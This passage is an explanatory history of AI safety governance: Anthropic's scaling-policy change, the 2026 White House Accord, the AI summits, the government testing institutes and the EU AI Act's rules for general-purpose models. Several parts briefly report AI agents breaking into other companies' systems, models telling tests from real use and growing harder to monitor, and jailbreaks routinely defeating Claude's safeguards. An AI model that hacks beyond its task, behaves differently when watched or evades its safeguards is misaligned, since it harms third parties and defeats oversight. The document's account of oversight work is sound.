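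Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". Its announcement gave further reasons. The tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick ones on biology, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the security planned for later levels might also be impossible for one company, since RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers would probably need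 help from national security agencies. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some now considered any developer's safety commitment worthless, and asked why others should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view after a negative first reaction. They accept the collective action problem and would rather have an honest policy than a pledge the company would not follow. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

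Their criticisms are still serious. An actual pause would have been a sacrifice that showed Anthropic believed its own warnings, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report that admits high risk but defends the release will attract much less attention. Other companies may copy the weaker promise and skip the new reports. And if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying for it harder than it does.

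Williams and Freund also point out that the pledge was never absolute. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the October 2024 version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The strict pledge therefore lasted about thirteen months, and the company did little to correct people who thought it was still in force.

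On this evidence, self-regulation worked for measures that a company could take alone without falling behind its competitors. Anthropic built its biological-weapons classifiers to comply with its own policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks. Self-regulation failed for the measure that would have made a company fall behind, before any company had to take it. Anthropic's new policy is better than the old one in some respects. Outside reviewers of a Risk Report may publish criticism of Anthropic as long as they protect confidential information, which no company had promised in 2025. But version 3.0 required such a review only for a highly capable model whose report Anthropic had heavily redacted. In April 2026 the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request reviews and approve the reviewers.

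### The second wave of promises, 2026

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The speed of development was also becoming a public issue. In July employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that the industry had to slow the improvement of its most capable models. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination across the industry, then cooperation between countries.

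Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), it would give third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. This goes well beyond the outside testing of 2023, when the developer chose what to show the experts and when. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem during training, or in a model used only internally. But access alone does not let the evaluator stop a release, and the slowdown itself remained a proposal.

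*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an independent assessment, published by METR that November, of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Microsoft's AI division had published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September and invited six weeks of public comment. Under the code, a model must never resist shutdown, expand its task without permission, adopt goals nobody gave it or hide its reasoning from human auditors.

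On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign. Both companies had been in the first group to make promises at the White House in 2023.

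The one-page text describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor and no standard method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

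| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Seven companies | Six companies |
| Main subject | Tests before release, security and public information | Controls during training and use, and checks on those controls |
| Outsiders' role | Test models and report flaws | Audit the company's controls |
| Who gets the results | The public, through reports on capabilities and limits | A committee of the company's board |
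| Link to law | In force until regulation covers the same issues | Measures may later become law |
| If a company breaks its promise | No penalty and no monitoring | No legal penalty; internal and outside checks may reveal it |

The Accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on supervision inside the company, because it gives three groups the job of checking whether the company complies, a job the commitments gave to nobody. It is weaker on public information, because its four layers include nothing like the 2023 promise to publish each system's capabilities and limits. An auditor could report a serious failure to the board committee without the public ever learning of it.

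Neither document gives the government a way to punish a breach. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The Federal Trade Commission can in principle treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would have to show that the company had misled its customers. California has a more direct route, because it can seek a fine if a large developer writes the Accord's controls into the framework it publishes under SB 53 and then ignores them.

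## AI summits and government testing institutes, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complained that the only people testing the most advanced AI models were the companies that built them. His government had begun to set up an alternative that April, with £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce based on the group that had run Britain's COVID-19 vaccine programme.

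At first the taskforce had a largely economic purpose, to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage adoption. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how that changed within weeks. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose models the taskforce would examine, met Sunak to discuss existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In June he announced one and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the letter calling for a pause in training, to lead the taskforce. The government had said in March that it was too early to regulate foundation models, so Britain began with diplomacy and testing instead of a law.

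### The Bletchley summit

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misused them or failed to control them. They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

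The declaration, unlike the 2023 white paper, also counted "relevant specific narrow AI" with dangerous capabilities as frontier AI, so a powerful model trained only on virus genomes could qualify.

The governments gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for testing such systems and encouraged them to be open about their plans. They set themselves the tasks of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and writing their own policies in response. Those policies could differ from country to country, and none of these responsibilities or tasks was binding.

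China's signature was the hardest to get. Some Conservative politicians opposed inviting China, and the organisers did not know whether it would accept. Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips a year earlier, but both governments endorsed the same description of the danger from AI. Ritchie and colleagues call the agreement the first joint commitment on AI risk by all the leading AI nations.

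The agreement with China did not extend to testing. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft discussed how governments and developers could test models together. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants.

Other governments also treated the summit as a deadline. Biden signed his executive order two days before it opened, and the United States announced a testing institute on the first day. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

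### From safety to impact

The participants had agreed to meet again, and the summit became a series.

| Summit | Main text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes |
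| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 88 countries and organisations at first | Yes | Yes |

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit together and dropped the word "safety" from its title. The Seoul Declaration listed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as goals. The summit still produced the most practical results of the series. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the governments agreed to link their testing institutes in a network.

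The Paris summit widened the agenda further to include jobs, energy use, investment and AI for public services. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement. The British government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity.

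A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, lists its subjects, which include access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and training. Secure and trusted systems were one of its seven pillars. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) correctly counts 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, though many headlines reported 88 countries. The total later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia.

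On one reading, the summits lost their purpose. Bletchley focused on a few models that might cause a catastrophe, while New Delhi was partly a trade fair. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called it a "grand success" and cited more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment, NewsX reported. Fortune (2026) found the week "thinner on binding commitments". The American signature on the declaration is also weak evidence of renewed cooperation. The declaration required nothing of the United States, and the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

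The other reading is that the agenda had been too narrow. Bernard Maissen, a senior Swiss official, told NDTV (*Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India*) that holding a summit in the Global South for the first time mattered because AI had to benefit everyone, not just advanced economies. A government without a frontier developer has little say over how OpenAI trains a model, and it has more immediate decisions to make about computing power, schools and whether AI products work in its people's languages.

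Countries outside the frontier had been part of the process since Bletchley, where Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed a text that mentioned the "development gap". The New Delhi summit gave them a larger share of the agenda. That was a real gain, but the leaders could have discussed development without giving dangerous capabilities so much less attention. The timing was also poor, because within four months the cyber capabilities of new models had become a national-security problem in Washington.

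The summits also suggest that governments could have a specific text or a long list of signatories, but not both. China endorsed the three broad declarations but not the Seoul text, which was tied most closely to the testing institutes.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, next to the UN telecommunications agency's annual AI for Good conference. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* gives the summit's two priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, which returns safety to the agenda alongside prosperity. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the work, and the Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on the summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab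 Emirates will host in 2028 (Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley disagreed about how dangerous AI was, as did scientists, so the governments supported a "State of the Science" report, which Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead. A minister told the UK Parliament that the report would collect the latest research on frontier AI's capabilities and risks. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before that year's summit.

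About 100 independent experts contributed to each full edition of the report. Some thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. It resembles the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, whereas the AI report's writers have the final say over its content. Governments therefore have less power to weaken the text, though they can also disown it more easily.

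The 2025 edition of the report was careful not to exaggerate the danger, even though Bengio had signed the pause letter and campaigned for California's SB 1047. It sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider social effects such as job losses. The experts agreed that capabilities had grown quickly and that no existing technique could reliably stop a model from behaving harmfully. They disagreed about whether AI might escape human control altogether. Some considered this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the probability modest but the consequences serious enough to deserve attention. They also left open whether progress would be slow or extremely fast.

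Bengio's team called the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless rules if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof.

The experts also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. They had already finished writing when OpenAI announced striking results for its o3 model in December 2024, so Bengio had to add a note about the results. His team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 for the same reason.

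By the 2026 edition, some of the evidence was firmer. Developers had added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, and models more often distinguished tests from real use. The experts still disagreed about the pace of progress up to 2030, the effect on employment and the likelihood of losing control, but they agreed that the systems of the time were not capable enough to escape control permanently. A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic could still shut the agents down, so the incidents do not refute the experts' judgement, but they make it less reassuring.

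The United States had taken part in the first edition and declined to back the second.

### What a testing institute does

A testing institute has to persuade developers to give it access to their models. They usually sign an agreement covering early access and the handling of confidential information. The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Even in Britain, most of the developers that had promised early access were slow to give it.

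The developer then provides the model, often in a version with weaker safeguards or none, because a normal chatbot may refuse to explain how to break into a server even if it is able to. Testers ask the model expert questions about biology, set it hacking exercises and give it long tasks to carry out alone. They also test the safeguards separately by trying to defeat them.

Finally, the testers report to the developer, which can fix problems before release, and to other parts of government. They may also publish some of their findings, as the British and American institutes did in November 2024 for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after its release. Before the release, they had tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. They found that publicly known jailbreaks could routinely get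 past the safeguards.

Neither institute could have prevented that. Such institutes are not regulators, so a developer that dislikes their findings can release the model anyway or stop cooperating. Relying on cooperation gives an institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, although it also gets testers in earlier than a hostile inspection might. Jack Clark of Anthropic praised the British institute for working as fast as a start-up and running large-scale tests as soon as it had access. His remark is good evidence that the institute was competent and had real access, but a tested company's approval cannot show that the tests were strict enough.

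Other countries built institutes too, mostly on smaller budgets.

| Country | Founded | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | £100 million initially |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | At least 30 staff planned |
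| France | January 2025 | Drawn from existing public bodies |
| Australia | November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

The EU's AI Office also belongs to the international network that governments agreed on in Seoul. Unlike the other members, it can demand information from developers and fine them. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have since run joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same model. In July 2025 they tried this with AI agents, looking at leaks of sensitive information and at cybersecurity. Agents are difficult to test because the final result may look right even if the steps were wrong. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake in the process, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss.

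### New names and new priorities

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute continued to test frontier models, but the government wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, that June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as more or less the same, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests of their models. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute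 to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reported that it would also assess "adversary" AI systems and the state of international competition. CAISI published one such assessment, of DeepSeek's models, that September.

In December 2025 the international network dropped "safety" from its name as well and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator.

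On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the new administration's priorities. The new agreements allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from across the government can take part. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change in an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

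The widely repeated figure of more than 40 American evaluations is CAISI's own count and comes from the same announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The count includes tests of unreleased models, but the announcement does not list the models or separate tests done before release from those done afterwards. The figure is therefore evidence of a busy testing programme, but it does not show that CAISI checked 40 models before their release.

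In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out that month's executive order on frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down the May announcement. CAISI continued testing internally. OpenAI lobbied to protect the unit and increase its resources, which suggests that developers don't always want weak testers. A company may prefer a civilian agency it knows to security officials who might delay its next release.

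In April the White House had forced out the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In October the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). Later that month CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Kratsios.

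In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent head and was still not publishing. Its $10 million budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others thought that working closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But the 2024 report on Claude had shown that testers could publish a useful summary without giving attackers instructions. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre had stopped publishing.

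## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The Council's December 2022 position on the AI Act would have let the European Commission decide later how the high-risk rules applied to general-purpose systems. On 14 June 2023, more than six months after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament adopted its own version, which placed duties directly on the developers of foundation models. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

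Before putting such a model on the market, a developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. It would also have had to document the model for firms that built on it and register it in an EU database. If the model generated text or images, the developer would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data. These duties did not depend on the model's power, so they would have applied equally to GPT-4 and to a new model the size of BERT.

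### Binding duties or codes of conduct

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text. In October 2023, while Spain chaired the Council, they moved towards a two-tier system that would place light duties on all foundation models and heavier ones on the most capable. This addressed the complaint that Parliament's version would burden small developers.

The plan nearly collapsed at a working meeting on 10 November. France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's officials walked out. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and at first face no penalty for breaking a code. The governments argued that the risk came from particular uses of AI, which the Act was supposed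 to regulate.

Two young companies had a lot to gain from this position. Mistral AI, founded in Paris that spring by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, was France's best hope of a rival to OpenAI. Its adviser and shareholder Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had backed an open letter in June in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's text would damage the continent's competitiveness. Germany had Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that announced about $500 million in funding a few days before the November meeting. Both companies wanted the law to regulate products rather than the underlying models.

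Mistral's connections make it likely that the company influenced the French government, but they don't prove that it wrote the policy. Italy took the same side although it had no developer of similar standing. The three governments also had a principled argument, the same one Jeremy Howard and the software associations had made. Its weakness was that a small company that builds on someone else's model cannot inspect or repair the model, as the French recruitment firm had already shown.

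The last round of talks began on 6 December and ran for 22 hours before a break. Negotiators announced a deal late on 8 December. Parliament got binding duties backed by fines, while the three governments got a demanding upper tier that covered very few models at the time, lighter treatment for open models, and codes of practice as the main way for companies to show they complied. The law now called these models "general-purpose AI models".

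President Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. All 27 governments still approved the text in February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its most powerful model without publishing the weights. This annoyed members of Parliament who had heard Mistral argue for an independent, open European industry.

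### What Articles 51 to 56 require

*Article 53* gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. The copyright policy must respect "opt-outs", the notices publishers use to exclude their work from data mining. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it.

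Developers of open models are exempt from the two documentation duties if the licence lets people use, modify and share the model and if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption makes sense because outsiders can examine an open model themselves. However, they cannot tell from the weights what the developer trained it on, so the copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

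The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. CSIS points out that American state laws set a much higher threshold, typically more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

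| Duty | Ordinary model | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

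The duties in the last row come from *Article 55*. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This last duty is harder to meet for an open model, because anyone can run the weights privately and the provider may never hear about an incident.

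Under *Article 51*, a model can enter the upper tier in two ways. It can have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 operations, or the Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market, so a small but popular model could qualify.

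Providers can contest classification by either route. Under *Article 52*, in the Commission's edition, a provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. A provider whose model the Commission designated must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

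Article 56 gave the idea of a code of conduct more force. It required the AI Office to ensure that a code of practice was ready by 2 May 2025, and it allowed the Commission to write binding common rules if there was no adequate code by 2 August. Companies therefore could not escape the duties by letting the talks fail, as they could have under the plan of November 2023.

### One model from notification to incident report

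Suppose an imaginary Canadian company, Larkspur, decides on 2 March 2026 to train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sell it in Europe. It already knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks, by 16 March. It does this by submitting a form through a secure EU website, months before the model is finished.

Larkspur encloses an argument that its model will be weak at programming and biology, and so will pose no systemic risk. The Commission replies that a forecast about an untrained model is not enough evidence. Larkspur must therefore meet all the duties in the last column of the table. It appoints a representative in Dublin, prepares the documentation and the training summary, and signs the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook whose safety chapter gives more precise instructions than the Act.

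Following the Code, Larkspur writes a safety framework. It tests whether the model can help with weapons and cyberattacks, brings in outside evaluators, adds safeguards and describes all this in a report for the AI Office. It releases the model in September. The Commission can read the report and ask questions, and it adds the model to a public list, but it does not approve the release or issue a licence.

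In November a customer in Lyon uses the model as an agent to check the security of its own network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network instead. Under the Code, Larkspur has five days from learning of a serious cybersecurity breach to send the AI Office a first report. It would have two days if the agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure such as a power grid, and ten if someone had died. Larkspur then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

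If the AI Office finds the account incomplete, it may send a formal request for information. Under the Commission's edition of *Article 91*, the request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or misleading answer. The Office can then examine the model or hire experts to do so. The strongest measures, listed in a recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024), are to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

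The maximum fine for a breach of the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Larkspur's turnover is €200 million, so its maximum fine is €15 million, or 7.5 percent of its turnover. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The 7 percent figure in many summaries of the Act applies to banned uses of AI.

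### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, wrote it over three public drafts. Nearly a thousand participants commented, including companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the model developers had extra meetings with the chairs.

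Two of the three chapters in the EU's code of practice apply to all general-purpose models. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for model documentation. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise to respect machine-readable opt-outs, collect data without bypassing paywalls, keep known piracy websites out of their web crawls and give copyright holders a contact for complaints.

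The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Every signatory must examine four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights. It then compares each risk with the limits in its framework, and must add safeguards or hold the model back if a risk is too high. The chapter also requires protection against theft of the model's weights, named people responsible for each risk, and monitoring after release.

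Most of this resembles the companies' own safety frameworks. But a company that signs the Code must send its framework and model reports to the AI Office, which has legal powers, even if the public sees only a summary. It must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless it cannot find any or the model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation without saying who must carry it out, and CSIS reads it as containing no duty to use third parties. A company outside the Code could therefore try to satisfy the Commission with very thorough tests of its own. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, overstated the Act's requirements when she told reporters in November 2026 that outside testing was an obligation under it (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

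On 1 August 2025, the Commission decided that the Code was adequate, one day before its power to impose common rules would have taken effect. CADE's report on the endorsement describes the Code as non-binding but likely to play a key role in showing compliance. By then 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The main Chinese developers did not sign.

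### Refusals and criticism

Meta had refused to sign the Code on 18 July. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The rule on outside evaluators gives that complaint some support. But a voluntary code may go beyond the law's minimum, and Meta remained subject to all of the Act's duties. A company that does not sign has to explain to the AI Office how its own measures comply, and can expect more questions.

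Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright chapter an overreach. This choice suggests that safety rules were not the hardest part for developers to accept. xAI had already promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, while restrictions on training data might have kept it from using material it needed to build models.

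Many companies that signed the Code were unhappy as well. Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development and use of AI. A week before the Code appeared, more than forty European companies, including Mistral, had asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years because the rules were unclear and overlapped.

Civil society groups had the opposite complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued that the developers' separate meetings gave them privileged access to the drafting. Rights organisations objected when the third draft moved discrimination from the list of compulsory risks to the optional list. The final text requires signatories to consider fundamental rights, but gives them much more freedom in how they address these rights than in how they address biological weapons. Authors' and publishers'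 associations thought the copyright chapter did too little to help their members enforce their rights.

A more basic criticism is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Three groups that work on AI policy, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make this objection in an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. The Code can require a careful report, but it cannot solve this problem alone, because someone outside the company needs the skill and access to notice what the report has left out.

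### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. EUbusiness reported that the AI Office planned to work closely with providers during that year, especially those that followed the Code.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and companies had complained that they could not prepare without them. Kinstellar's *New Pressure, New Delays* (2025) lists the main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and more freedom to process sensitive data to correct bias. The Commission also proposed giving the AI Office sole supervision over systems built on general-purpose models. In the final law, the Office's sole supervision covers systems whose provider also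 developed the model.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to begin. It delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them. Article 55 still has the wording legislators adopted in 2024.

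The Act's rules for general-purpose models therefore took effect before its rules for high-risk uses, even though the 2021 proposal was mostly about high-risk uses. OpenAI has had duties as a model developer since August 2025, but a French firm that uses one of its models to rank job applicants has no high-risk duties until the end of 2027.

### Enforcement from August 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The Commission wanted to know what Mythos could do, but it was near the end of its year without powers and could only request access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that officials had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access, whereas OpenAI had offered them its own cyber model. Britain's AI Security Institute,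 which also has no power to demand access, had already tested Mythos. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models.

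It is less clear that the Office has enough people to use all this. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. One group's estimate doesn't establish how many people the Office needs, but forty people have to keep track of more than thirty models above the threshold and companies that employ thousands.

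The first test came from that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. On 31 July, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission before the public. Private reporting had worked to that extent, but Virkkunen later admitted the Commission had learned of some other cases from the press.

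On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Most recipients were therefore contacted over missing summaries, a failure that is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment.

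On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had received individual incident reports but lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission also asked how the companies had since changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

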